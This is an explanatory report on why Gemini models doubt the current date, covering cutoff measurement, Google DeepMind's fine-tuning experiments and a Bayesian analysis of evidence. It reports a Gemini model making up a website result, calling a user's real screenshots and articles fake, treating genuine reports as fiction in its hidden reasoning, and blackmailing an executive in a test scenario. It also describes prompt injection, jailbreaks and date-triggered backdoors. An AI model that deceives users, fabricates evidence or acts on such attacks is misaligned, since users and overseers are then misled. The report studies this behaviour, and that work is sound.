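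*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff that a developer reports from the effective cutoff, the date that a model's knowledge of a particular source reflects. One model can have several effective cutoffs, because some of its sources may be more current than others. To find them, the researchers compared how well a model predicted versions of the same material from different dates. The effective cutoffs often differed drastically from the reported ones. Ai2 gives two reasons. A recent copy of the web can still include outdated pages, and software that removes near-duplicate text can make it hard to tell which version of a page remains in the training data.

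Van Adrichem and colleagues compared this method with their own. On their 13 base models, its estimates differed from the training cutoff by 2.71 years on average, against 0.85 years for the associative year. For one model, RedPajama-7B, the method gave June 2019, four years before the data ended. The comparison shows that verb tense is a better guide to when the data ended. But an effective cutoff describes a model's knowledge of particular documents, so it can differ from the training cutoff without being wrong.

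Anthropic publishes both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" for its models, and the second can be earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on data up to July 2025, but its knowledge is most extensive and reliable up to January 2025. A 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one model whose two dates are the same and others whose dates are five months apart. *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, an Anthropic tutorial for users, describes models' knowledge as thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche".

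Models also tend to give an early date when asked for their own cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compares such answers with the developers' figures and with the researchers' own measurements. The researchers asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and used a statistical method to find the dates at which its performance dropped. Of the 23 models whose developers had stated a cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date than the developer did and the other six gave the same month.

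Some of the errors were large. xAI's Grok 4 gave its cutoff as late 2023, but it answered questions well about events up to late 2024, which is also when xAI said the data ended. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, although its performance did not drop until September 2023 and OpenAI gives a cutoff in mid-2024. Thin coverage of the last few months cannot explain an error of two years or more. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the model very cautious about what it claims to know. The model could also have learned the date from other models' answers. September 2021 is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early days of ChatGPT, and people have posted many ChatGPT answers online. The benchmark does not test this explanation.

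A correct answer does not necessarily mean that a model can judge its own knowledge. Four of the six models that agreed with their developers were Llama models from Meta. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) explains that the template used to prepare conversations for Llama includes a fixed line giving December 2023 as the cutoff, directly above the line for today's date. Llama models that received this template could simply repeat the cutoff written there.

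Stated cutoffs can also be a poor guide to what a model has learned. Meta gives a cutoff of December 2023 for Llama 3.3 70B, but the model's performance on the news test fell in February 2023 and again that September. On the economic questions, Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped to the level of guessing after mid-2021, though it still produced claims of knowing the answers for almost two years beyond that point. The gap between the two tests is consistent with a model having several effective cutoffs, since it may learn major news events up to a much later date than monthly exchange rates.

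GPT-5, by contrast, was right about when its knowledge ended. Its accuracy and its claims to know the answers both ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. But it was a poor judge of which individual facts it knew from before then, and often denied knowledge that it had. For example, it said that it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, and then picked the correct figure from four options. It was right about 61 per cent of the facts it claimed not to know, compared with about 27 per cent expected from guessing.

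A stated cutoff can also be earlier than the limit of a model's real knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model may know about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff. Developers sometimes give a date that covers only the pre-training data, and material they later collect from users can contain newer information. *Re-Search* (2026) lists a stated cutoff of about May 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but also cites an audit of the model's behaviour that put its effective cutoff in July.

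The news test included Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Gemini 3. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash's own estimate of its cutoff was July 2024, and Pęzik and colleagues found drops in its performance at March and June 2024. Its estimate was closer to the measured result than Google's date. But after the second drop, it declined to answer or evaded 99 per cent of the questions. The test does not show whether it lacked the later knowledge or had learned to decline questions about that period.

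Users on Google's developer forum reported that Gemini 2.5 put the current date in April or May 2024. That is shortly before the cutoff date the Flash model gave, although at least one of these users was using the larger Pro model. A model that assumed its data ended in mid-2024, and did not allow for the time since, would give 2024 as the current year throughout 2025. Gemini 3 may have arrived at 2024 this way, but neither the news test nor the Stanford experiments can confirm it.

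## Why does Gemini doubt the date?

In experiments published in 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini learns to disbelieve the date largely in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by imitating responses from another model that already has the trait. An old training cutoff does not explain why Gemini rejects a later date when a user, a document or the system prompt supplies one. Users and bloggers have proposed several causes, but they could not retrain the model to test them.

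### Guesses from outside Google

Storyboard18 and a participant in *Time craziness from the past* assumed the simplest explanation, that old training data is the whole cause. A reply in raoul's forum thread suggested a wrong system timestamp as another possible cause. Jeff Kaufman wrote in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* that the model's "base state" seemed to be a conviction that it was 2024, which search then had to correct.

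Old data alone does not explain what happened to the user who started the *Time craziness* thread. This user told Gemini 2.5 that the date was 29 March 2025 and sent a screenshot of a phone showing the date, which the model called "hypothetical". If the model had only lacked recent information, it could have taken the date from the screenshot. It also claimed to have opened a link to a website that displays the current time and found the date May 2024 there. The live page could not have shown that date, so the model probably made up the result.

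Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause. In this stage of training, developers score a model's attempts at tasks and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports Blair's speculation that Google had trained Gemini in this way on too many evaluations, and that the model had come to treat almost anything as a possible evaluation. She also guessed that this habit had raised its test scores, so nobody at Google DeepMind removed it. On this view, Gemini treats a document with a date in the future as invented test material.

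Blair's evidence comes from her own use of the model. When she asked Gemini 3 to edit her newsletter, it classed her reports on recent events as fiction in its reasoning, partly because it did not accept that OpenAI's GPT-5 was a real model. Its edits gave no sign of this. Gemini also often told her that there was a more than 99 per cent chance it was in a simulated environment. When she asked during a casual coding task how likely it was to be in an evaluation, its estimates ranged from 10 to 65 per cent. These answers show that Gemini readily expresses suspicion, but they do not explain how it learned to do so. Her question may also have prompted some of the suspicion.

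In a study of Gemini's behaviour in ethical tests, Google DeepMind also thought it plausible that the model is unusually inclined to see contrived situations as puzzles or simulations. The study did not examine whether RL caused this tendency.

A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggested that Gemini might doubt the date because it was trained to resist manipulation, particularly prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. As the commenter understood it, these attacks often work by getting a model to accept strange claims about its situation, so a model trained to resist them might also reject strange claims that are true.

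This would fit Gemini's accusation that Karpathy was tricking it. It would also fit another reader's report about AI Village, a project in which AI models work on open-ended tasks. Commenting under a Google DeepMind post, that reader said Gemini 2.5 Pro had written there that a "hostile, intelligent adversary" was manipulating its environment. But the reader who proposed this explanation said they had a limited understanding of these attacks and offered no evidence that Google's defences against them had caused the doubt.

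### How Google DeepMind measures date disbelief

In February 2026, another reader of Kaufman's post asked whether Google DeepMind's alignment team had known about the problem. By June, the company's Language Model Interpretability team, which studies how models work, was measuring it. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), the fourth in the team's series of informal research updates, examined date disbelief along with two other behaviours that Gemini showed and the comparison models did not. Gemini expressed negative emotion when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, and it blackmailed a company executive in a contrived scenario.

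To measure date disbelief, the researchers gave the model 800 prompts that asked it to summarise documents dated 2026. A second language model, called an autorater, judged whether each response expressed doubt that the year was 2026. The score is the percentage of responses that did.

A model can summarise a document without deciding whether its date is genuine, so any doubt it expresses is its own addition. The same was true when Gemini edited Blair's newsletter. The measure covers the model's reasoning as well as its answer, which matters because in Kaufman's and Blair's examples the answer looked normal and the doubt appeared only in the reasoning. Google's researchers can also read Gemini's full reasoning instead of a summary of it.

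The score does not distinguish a passing remark about an odd date from a long argument that the document is a forgery. It also does not show whether the model would back down if a user objected, because no one objects in this test. Google DeepMind does not specify whether the prompts stated the current date. If they did not, the model had only the document's date as evidence, and some caution about it would be more reasonable than in Kaufman's case, where the prompt gave the current time.

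Outsiders cannot easily check these points. One reader asked Google DeepMind to publish some or all of the 800 prompts. The post presents the scores in charts without exact figures, and the researchers' description makes clear the direction of the large differences but not their precise size.

### Gemini without reinforcement learning

Blair's guess implies that Gemini should doubt the date less without RL. The third update, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), reports experiments on models trained this way. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained and trained them on Gemini's usual mixture of SFT examples, leaving out RL and the other later stages. They compared these SFT-only models with the public production versions.

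The safety tests measured whether a model would break ethical rules to reach a target or cheat when asked to make a program run faster. They also measured how often it answered harmful requests, refused harmless ones, or recognised that it was being evaluated. The researchers also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts from AI Studio and used autoraters to look for particular behaviours in the reasoning and responses.

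The SFT-only models and the production models had very similar results. Google DeepMind had not expected this and concluded that pre-training and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. The researchers warned against applying this conclusion to other companies' models and said it might change in future versions of Gemini. They also thought many of the cases the autoraters flagged in the user prompts were false alarms.

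The fourth update also reports that Gemini 3 Flash already expressed disbelief about the date after pre-training and SFT, before any RL. This counts against the simplest version of Blair's guess, that RL on artificial tasks made the model doubt the date. RL could still have contributed indirectly, because the responses a model imitates in SFT may come from another model that may have learned the behaviour through RL. Google DeepMind mentions RL as one way of giving a teacher model a behaviour that later models copy.

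Readers of the third update raised several objections. One suggested that the SFT-only and production models might be similar because Google is bad at using RL to make its models safer, rather than because SFT is especially powerful. This reader compared Gemini with the early Bing chatbot, which had insisted that the year was 2022 and which the reader described as poorly trained for safety. Another reader replied that the writer Gwern had speculated that Microsoft trained that chatbot using only SFT, with no RL. The two disagreed about how Microsoft trained the chatbot, and neither had documents to support their account.

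The objection may be right about Gemini's safety training in general, but it makes little difference to date disbelief, because Flash already doubts the date before Google's RL begins. Another reader asked how much of the similarity came from pre-training and how much from SFT. That question matters more, because the comparison did not separate the two.

### Training Gemini on other models' responses

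To separate them, the researchers compared two complete training processes and then swapped parts between them, a method they call post-training diffing. The first process was that of Gemini 3 Flash, which produces date disbelief. The second was that of Olmo 3, a successor to the OLMo2 models in the Stanford study. Olmo 3 did not show date disbelief after its own SFT.

The two models differ in their pre-training, in the prompts used for SFT, and in the responses to those prompts. Any of these could be the source of the trait. The researchers therefore took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and prepared four sets of responses to them:

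- the original responses from Olmo's training data, which came from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1
- new responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro
- new responses from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI
- new responses from GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai

They trained the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately, then gave each resulting model the 800 prompts about documents from 2026. The model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses still doubted the date, but the models trained on the original Olmo responses, Kimi's responses and GLM's responses did not.

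Only the model trained on Gemini's responses doubted the date. All four models used Olmo's prompts and differed only in the responses, so the responses must have caused the doubt. If pre-training had fixed the trait in Flash, all four models would have shown it. Gemini's own SFT prompts weren't necessary either, since the doubt appeared without them. None of the three models trained on other responses doubted the date, which makes it unlikely that something peculiar to Olmo's data had suppressed the doubt.

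This is also the best evidence against the explanation in the press. All four models started from the same version of Gemini 3 Flash, with the same pre-training data and cutoff. A document from 2026 was newer than almost everything in that data, but only the model that had imitated Gemini 3.1 Pro kept doubting such documents. Old data is therefore not sufficient for date disbelief, though it may be necessary, since a model has little reason to question a year that its training data covers well.

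The researchers also tested the teacher models. Teachers with higher scores generally produced students with higher scores. On date disbelief, the teachers always scored higher than their students, so the students picked up only part of the trait. On blackmail, the students scored higher than their teachers. Google DeepMind concluded that students do not copy every trait of a teacher, and suggested that these prompts may have passed on some traits but not others.

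In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's responses even when the responses have nothing to do with that trait. This requires both models to have started training from the same initial parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not, so Google DeepMind considers subliminal learning an unlikely explanation.

Negative emotion followed a different pattern. Its score fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's SFT prompts with Olmo's, but it hardly depended on which model had written the responses. Gemini's doubts about the date and its expressions of distress therefore seem to have different sources, though both can appear when a user keeps contradicting it. This also makes it less likely that Flash learns a single "Gemini" character in SFT and adopts all its habits together.

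The researchers did not run the reverse experiment, training Flash on Gemini's SFT prompts with another model's responses. Training on Olmo's prompts with Gemini's responses is enough to pass on the trait, but Gemini's prompts might strengthen it or be an additional cause.

### Replacing responses and removing them

To find out which of Gemini's responses passed on the trait, the researchers first mixed the two sets at random, using Gemini's response for some prompts and the original Olmo response for the others. Date disbelief increased smoothly as the share of Gemini responses grew. It might have jumped suddenly if the trait had depended on Flash seeing some small number of examples.

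They then chose prompts by subject. An autorater picked out every prompt for which either Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date, 734 of the 10,000. The researchers replaced the responses to these prompts or left the prompts out altogether, with the following results:

| Training data for the 734 prompts | Training data for the other 9,266 prompts | Date disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Present |
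| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | Absent |
| None (prompts left out) | Gemini's responses | Almost the same as with all of Gemini's responses |
| None (prompts left out) | Olmo's responses | Almost the same as with all of Olmo's responses |

About 7 per cent of the prompts were therefore enough to give Flash the trait if Gemini had written the responses, or to prevent it if the responses came from Olmo's data. But leaving out the same prompts had almost no effect. This is the central result of the update, because leaving out bad examples is the obvious way for a developer to remove unwanted behaviour.

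In the second and third rows of the table, Flash learned from the same 9,266 Gemini responses, none of them about dates. These alone were enough to make it doubt that the year was 2026. To avoid the doubt, Flash also needed examples of a different way of handling dates, which 734 responses from Olmo's data provided. Gemini's own responses to the 734 date prompts are therefore not necessary for date disbelief in the ordinary sense, although Google DeepMind calls the prompts both sufficient and necessary.

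The doubt in the third row probably comes from Gemini's responses on other subjects. The last row rules out the explanation that Flash, with no examples about dates, fell back on a suspicion it had acquired in pre-training. If that were the cause, Flash should also have doubted the date when the 734 prompts were left out and all the other responses came from Olmo's data, but it did not.

Google DeepMind offers two explanations for how responses on other subjects could have this effect. First, some of them may contain milder versions of the trait that a filter misses. For example, a response might treat an ordinary premise as hypothetical without mentioning a date, and Flash might extend the habit to dates. Second, a model in training may infer what sort of assistant would have written all the responses it sees. If Gemini's remaining responses suggest an assistant that would also doubt the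 date, Flash may adopt the doubt without having seen an example of it. The researchers consider the smooth increase in the random mixtures mild evidence for the second explanation, but they could not decide between the two. They also do not know which individual responses transmit the trait.

The filter removed a prompt if either response mentioned a date, whether or not it questioned one, so an overly narrow filter is unlikely to explain why the score hardly changed. The autorater may have missed some dates, but it would have had to miss many relevant ones to produce that result.

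A later experiment on writing style also found that a habit largely survived the removal of its clearest examples from the training data. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* (2026), the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write responses that displayed desirable traits, and trained Gemini 3 Flash on them. Many of these responses opened by directly agreeing with or rejecting the user's premise. When the researchers removed those responses and repeated the training, the share of Flash's responses that opened this way fell only from 52 to 41 per cent. Removing responses that opened by validating the user's feelings reduced that habit from 26 to 20 per cent. However, an opening sentence is much simpler than a belief about the date, and Flash may have used such openings to some extent without this training.

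### Simulations, role-play and refusals

The researchers repeated the procedure with other groups of prompts that they thought might matter. The largest group had 2,327 prompts, three times as many as the group with dates. For each prompt in it, one of the responses mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Exchanging these responses changed date disbelief no more than exchanging those of a random group of the same size.

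This weakens the idea that Gemini doubts the date because it generally suspects that its surroundings are artificial. If that were the cause, we would expect the responses about simulations to pass on the doubt especially well. In Kaufman's examples, Gemini went from an unexpected date to the conclusion that the search results were simulated. The experiment fits that order better than the reverse.

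However, the result depends on whether the autorater recognised the right responses. It found responses questioning whether the model is in a simulation for almost a quarter of the prompts, which is surprisingly many for a random sample of another model's training data. If it also counted responses that mentioned simulations for ordinary reasons, as a programming answer might, they would have diluted any effect.

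Another group, of 540 prompts with role-play in one of the responses, also had no special influence on date disbelief, but it strongly influenced blackmail. Google DeepMind interprets this to mean that Gemini often blackmails the executive because it tends to play along with a role, and that Flash learns this tendency from the responses. If Gemini were only playing a role when it doubted the date, the role-play responses should have influenced date disbelief too.

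The two remaining groups were the 210 prompts that Gemini or Olmo had refused, and the 89 of those that came from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for teaching models to handle harmful requests. These groups are the closest the experiments come to testing the guess about training against manipulation, and they did not affect date disbelief more than expected. But 210 prompts are only about 2 per cent of the total, and refusing a harmful request is not the same as resisting a hidden instruction, so the result is only weak evidence about prompt injection. A small group can still have an effect, though, as using Gemini's responses for just the 89 WildGuardMix prompts increased blackmail.

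### How the teacher model may have acquired the trait

The experiments show how date disbelief can pass from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash, but not how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also cannot be the source of the disbelief in the Gemini 3 model that Karpathy used in November 2025, because 3.1 Pro is a later version. Google DeepMind does not name the model or models that generated the responses in Gemini's regular SFT data.

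If an earlier Gemini model wrote some of Gemini 3's training data, Gemini 3 could have inherited the trait from it. The researchers call the trait "hereditary", and the complaints in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* show that a similar problem existed before Gemini 3. This is consistent with inheritance, but Google could also have caused the problem in both generations by training them in similar ways.

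Blair's guess about RL and the reader's guess about prompt injection could both still be right about an earlier model in such a chain. A teacher model could also have learned from sensible examples of questioning doubtful dates, then begun to question correct ones. Something similar happened when the researchers tried to teach Flash to ask for clarification of unclear questions. Each training example was reasonable by itself, but Flash began to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Nobody has tested whether the same thing happens with dates.

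The trait may also be less specific to Gemini than Google DeepMind's comparison suggests. The reader who asked for the 800 prompts had also run the informal test in which Gemma models doubted the date only slightly more than Qwen3.5. Google DeepMind's reported comparison covered Olmo, Kimi, GLM and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, but not Qwen3.5. The reader had to use other prompts, so the two comparisons can't settle how Gemini and Qwen3.5 differ.

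If Qwen3.5 does doubt the date to some extent, models can probably acquire the habit without imitating Gemini. Some doubt may be common among models that read documents from after their cutoff, and Gemini's training may make it stronger. QwQ-32B, one of the two models that generated Olmo's original responses, is an older Qwen model, and those responses did not pass date disbelief on to Flash. Versions of Qwen may therefore differ in this respect as much as models from different companies do.

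Google DeepMind describes its results as preliminary, and no outside group has repeated them. The company has reason to follow them up, though, because *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists the updates among the work of a research area that collaborates with the Gemini teams to bring its findings into production. To find the origin of the trait, the researchers could apply their method to the teacher, training the pre-trained version of Gemini 3.1 Pro on responses from other models and then adding the RL stage. If the doubt appeared only after RL, that would support Blair's guess. If it appeared only when the SFT data included Gemini responses, the researchers would look next at the model that wrote them.

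## How much evidence should have changed the model's mind?

Some doubt about a date can be reasonable. Without a search tool, a model sees only what the developer and the user send it, and either may send something false. Whether Gemini 3 had good reason to reject Karpathy's evidence depends on how likely it was, before he showed any, that the year was 2025, and on how easily a user could have faked the evidence. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, combines the two.

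The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of hypothesis A against hypothesis B are the probability of A divided by the probability of B. When new evidence E comes in, the odds change as follows:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

Here P(E | A) is the probability of seeing the evidence if A is true. The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the evidence is ten times as likely under A as under B, the odds of A increase tenfold. If the evidence is equally likely under both, the odds stay the same, even if it looks impressive.

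This formula is only a standard for judging what Gemini 3 wrote, because a language model does not work through it when answering. The probabilities below are illustrative, since Gemini 3's actual confidence that the year was 2024 is unknown.

### What year a model should expect

Google DeepMind gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro's training data. Nobody can use a finished model before its training data ends, so no user can have talked to it in 2024. A model with accurate information about its own cutoff could have ruled out 2024 before Karpathy typed anything.

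Gemini 3 may have been unable to identify its training cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite Karpathy's case as an example of the harm from "misidentifying data cutoff date". But even a model that places its cutoff too early can infer that the present is probably later than that estimate, because models are released months after their cutoff and then stay in use for some time.

Models often come out many months after their training cutoff. According to dates from Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 came out four months after its stated cutoff and Grok 4 nine months after. Gemini 3 Pro came out almost ten months after its cutoff. Gemini 3 could not have learned of these releases from data ending in January 2025, but older models had similar gaps. The GPT-4o version in the same benchmark dates from August 2024, ten months after its October 2023 cutoff.

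A model usually stays in use for a year or more after its release. In Google's list of model versions, both versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro lasted exactly a year, Gemini 1.0 Pro lasted 14 months, and Gemini 2.0 Flash lasted almost 16. According to Google Cloud's dates, the preview of Gemini 3 Pro lasted only about four months, and roughly a third of that time was in 2025.

A rough prior follows from these figures. Suppose that a model's release comes between four and ten months after its data ends, with every delay in that range equally likely, and that people then use it evenly for 12 months. A conversation at a random moment in that period falls in each year with these probabilities:

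| Assumed end of training data | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| July 2024 | under 1% | 82% | 17% |
| January 2025 | 0% | 33% | 67% |

Given its true cutoff, Gemini 3's best single guess for the year would have been 2026. The middle row uses the cutoff that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave for itself, which still makes 2024 very unlikely. Shortening the period of use to four months raises the probability of 2024 only to about 2 per cent. Even a model that put its cutoff at the end of 2023, more than a year too early, should have given 2025 a higher probability than 2024.

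The fine-tuned OLMo2 models gave the year their data ended as the current year, so their answers didn't account for the time that passes before a model is released and while it is in use.

### Evidence that a user could fake

Karpathy claimed that it was 2025, which an honest user in 2026 would not say, so the year must be 2024 or 2025. An honest user in 2024 would have no articles from November 2025 to show, so either it is 2025 and the user is honest, or it is 2024 and the user is forging evidence.

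Suppose a model gives 2025 a prior probability of only 1 per cent. If it is actually 2024, there is a 5 per cent chance that the user will show the model forged documents dated 2025 that look exactly like genuine ones. Out of 10,000 such conversations, 100 take place in 2025, and in all of them the user shows genuine documents. The other 9,900 take place in 2024, and in 495 of them the user shows forgeries. Documents dated 2025 therefore appear in 595 conversations, of which 100 really take place in 2025, so seeing them should raise the model's probability of 2025 from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent.

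If the prior probability of 2025 is instead 95 per cent, then of 10,000 conversations, 9,500 take place in 2025 and 500 in 2024, and 25 of those 500 are with forgers. This prior is lower than the middle row of the table would justify if 2024 and 2025 were the only options. After the model sees the same documents, the probability of 2025 should be 99.7 per cent.

The model's prior matters far more here than its suspicion of users. If half of all users in 2024 were forgers, the model that started at 95 per cent would still end at 97 per cent. Documents that a forger can copy perfectly may not raise the probability that it is 2025, but they cannot lower it. The 5 per cent figure is probably far too high, though, for a lie about the date. If only one user in 1,000 would forge such evidence, even the model that started at 1 per cent should reach 91 per cent.

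If Gemini 3's replies reflected anything like a probability, it must have been unusually sure that the year was 2024. If it had put 60 per cent on 2024, as the fine-tuned OLMo2-1B did on the last year of its data, and 40 per cent on 2025, Karpathy's documents should have raised 2025 to 93 per cent, even if 5 per cent of users would forge such documents.

More documents of the same kind would not have raised the probability of 2025 above 17 per cent. The ones the model saw raised it that far only by ruling out honest users writing in 2024. They did nothing to separate 100 honest users from 495 forgers, because a user willing to forge one article can forge ten. The likelihood ratio between honesty and forgery is therefore 1 for every document.

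Real forgeries are rarely perfect, and a long series of articles gives a forger more chances to contradict himself. If an honest user were twice as likely as a forger to produce each document, and the documents were independent, five of them would raise a probability of 17 per cent to 87 per cent. This only works if the model can tell a good document from a bad one, which Gemini 3 evidently could not do with Karpathy's pictures.

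The subjects of the articles were not especially suspicious. According to the news site BusinessGhana, Karpathy's headlines included Warren Buffett's investment in Alphabet and a delay to the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Such headlines would be easy to invent, but they are also the kind of news a person would expect to see a year later.

### Deception as a rival explanation

The physicist E. T. Jaynes explained in his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003) how strong evidence can fail to persuade a rational person. His example, in the section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, is a published experiment on extrasensory perception in which Gloria Stewart guessed cards, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. In 37,100 guesses, she would be expected to get about 7,420 right by chance, give or take 77. The experimenters reported 9,410 correct answers.

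The blog post *miracles and why not to believe them* puts the probability of getting this result by chance at about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁹. Someone who considers only chance and telepathy as explanations has to give telepathy a probability that starts with more than 100 nines after the decimal point.

Jaynes did not believe Stewart was telepathic, because the report had other possible explanations. The experimenters could have made mistakes in their records, left out Stewart's bad days or invented the data, and Stewart could have used a hidden mirror. He called all of these "deception", whether deliberate or not. If deception was about as likely as telepathy to produce the reported figures, the figures cannot favour telepathy, and the comparison depends on the priors. Jaynes put the prior odds of telepathy at about one in ten billion and considered each kind of deception more likely.

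A more spectacular result would only have made Jaynes more confident of deception. He concluded that "a person may tell the truth and not be believed" by people who reason consistently.

Similarly, a model with a 1 per cent prior for 2025 should assign a low probability to forgery before seeing the documents and 83 per cent afterwards, since 495 of the 595 conversations with documents involve a forger. Suspicion of Karpathy would therefore have been consistent with such a prior.

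But Gemini's prior was itself unreasonable. Jaynes had never seen telepathy, and accepting it would have meant giving up much of what he knew about the world, whereas the arrival of 2025 contradicts nothing that a model learned from data about 2024. Jaynes's example of meteorites is closer to Gemini's case. When the French mathematician Laplace was young, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky as folklore, because they had rarely seen it happen and it seemed to conflict with mechanics. They changed their minds after a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that scientists could study.

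A reasoner can also go wrong by leaving out a hypothesis. This gives the hypothesis a prior of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise. The telepathy researchers left out deception. A user in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* reported that the model became certain it was April 2024 and that the user was somehow sending it information from 2025. The model apparently did not accept the simpler explanation that it had the year wrong.

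### Why search results count for more

Jaynes himself met with disbelief when he and a colleague, G. L. Bretthorst, found a way to extract far more detail from signals such as those in nuclear magnetic resonance experiments. Jaynes thought other scientists would have immediately believed a claim of a 50 per cent improvement, but the real improvement was many times larger and made the two look like charlatans. They won the doubters over partly by giving away their computer programs, so anyone could test the method on data they chose.

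The search tool similarly removed the possibility of deception by the user. The model writes the query and receives the results from Google, so the user cannot alter them. Karpathy's thumbnails also came from Google, but he uploaded them himself, and a dishonest user could have changed them first. The same picture can therefore be much stronger evidence when it arrives through the search tool.

Suppose that search results from 2025 are 100 times as likely if the user is honest as they are if it is 2024 and the user is a forger. Only about five of the 495 forgers in the earlier example could then produce such results, so the 100 honest users would make up about 95 per cent of the remaining conversations. Articles could not raise that share, however many there were, if forged and genuine ones were indistinguishable.

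With these figures, if the prior probability of 2025 is between about 0.05 and 4.8 per cent, it stays below 50 per cent after the documents and rises above 50 per cent after the search. A consistent reasoner who started in that range would have rejected Karpathy's evidence and then accepted Google's, as Gemini 3 did, so the sudden change of mind was not irrational in itself.

A model may also suspect its tools, because developers can write tools that return any text and people who test models sometimes simulate the web. If one forger in five also controlled the search results, 99 forgers would remain alongside the 100 honest users, and the probability that the year is 2025 would rise to only about 50 per cent. A model that starts with a low prior and distrusts its tools can therefore remain doubtful even after a successful search.

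In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, Jeff Kaufman quotes reasoning of this kind from Gemini 3, which took the date in its prompt as further evidence that the search results were simulated. This inference would be sound if the year were certainly 2024, because a false date in the prompt suggests a test. But Gemini 3 assumed it knew the year when it should have been trying to work it out. Operators routinely put the correct date in their prompts, so for a model that is unsure of the year, the date in the prompt is good evidence.

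### Reading evidence to fit a belief

Gemini 3 also claimed to see signs of forgery in genuine pictures. People judge evidence in a similar way when it bears on something they already believe. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 undergraduates, some for the death penalty and some against it, and gave them two supposed studies of whether it deters crime. Each student saw one study that seemed to confirm their view and one that seemed to contradict it.

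Lord and colleagues report that supporters and opponents each found the study that agreed with them, including its methods, more convincing. Mixed evidence therefore led the two groups to report changes of opinion in opposite directions. In two experiments on how this happens, described in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, came up with more objections to them, and so judged them weaker.

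A person with good grounds for a belief can reasonably suspect a flaw in a study that contradicts it, as Jaynes did with the telepathy experiment. The mistake is to dismiss the study because of the belief and then count the dismissed study as further support for the belief. If a model calls a picture fake only because it believes the year is 2024, that judgment is not new evidence about the year or the user's honesty.

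Naming false signs of forgery makes the model's error worse if it treats them as new evidence. Suppose a model assigns 2025 a probability of 17 per cent, then claims to find a detail ten times as common in forgeries as in genuine pictures. If it believes its own claim, that probability falls to 2 per cent.

A careful search for signs of forgery would have been difficult in any case. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card*, which describes one of Google's image generators, lists small text as a weakness and notes that it is often blurry. But lettering in a genuine thumbnail is often blurry too, because the picture is small. A detail common in both real and generated images has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Karpathy did not specify which details Gemini 3 pointed to, so blurry text is only an example of how weak such clues can be.

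The comparison with people has limits. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias of this kind in four follow-up studies, but *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a later paper in *Psychological Science*, found that mixed evidence seldom makes moderate views more extreme. Karpathy's account also does not show that Gemini 3 became more certain as he showed it more pictures.

BusinessGhana was not surprised that a model trained on human writing would refuse to change its mind and imagine evidence for its own view. The model may well have learned this pattern from human writing, but in experiments Google DeepMind traced Gemini's doubt about the date largely to a later stage of training. It did not measure whether the models also invented signs of forgery.

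### The case for suspicion

A model shouldn't believe everything a user tells it. The Gemini 3 Pro model card lists jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, as one of the model's main risks and describes them as "still an open research problem". Google DeepMind also describes red teaming, in which specialists and automated systems try to make the model misbehave. Karpathy was using the model before its public release, when much of its use was probably testing.

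Researchers give models false dates, as van Adrichem and colleagues did in their tests. They also warn that an attacker can manipulate the current year to trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that training has tied to a particular cue. A model that accepted every date would be easier to exploit this way. Anyone can now generate a convincing photograph or news page, so a picture from a stranger is weaker evidence than it used to be.

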